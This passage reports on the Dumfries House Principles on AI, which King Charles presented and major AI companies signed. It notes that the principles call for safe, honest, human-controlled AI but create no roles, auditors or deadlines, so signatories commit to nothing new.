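On 4 December, the day after the task force met, King Charles presented another pledge, a set of ten principles, at Buckingham Palace. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), he had gathered leading figures from the AI industry at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and confidential discussions followed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the companies that agreed to the principles.

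According to LaCasse, the principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. They also cover prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that humans should keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions, and that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

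Neither these accounts nor the foundation's announcement mentions a role, committee, auditor or deadline. The principle on human responsibility comes closest, since a company that took it seriously would have to decide which human is responsible for which decision. Microsoft and Google had to decide this after publishing their own principles in 2018, and both set up review bodies to do it. By 2026 every company known to have agreed to the Dumfries House Principles had already published its own principles or safety framework, so each could sign without creating anything new.
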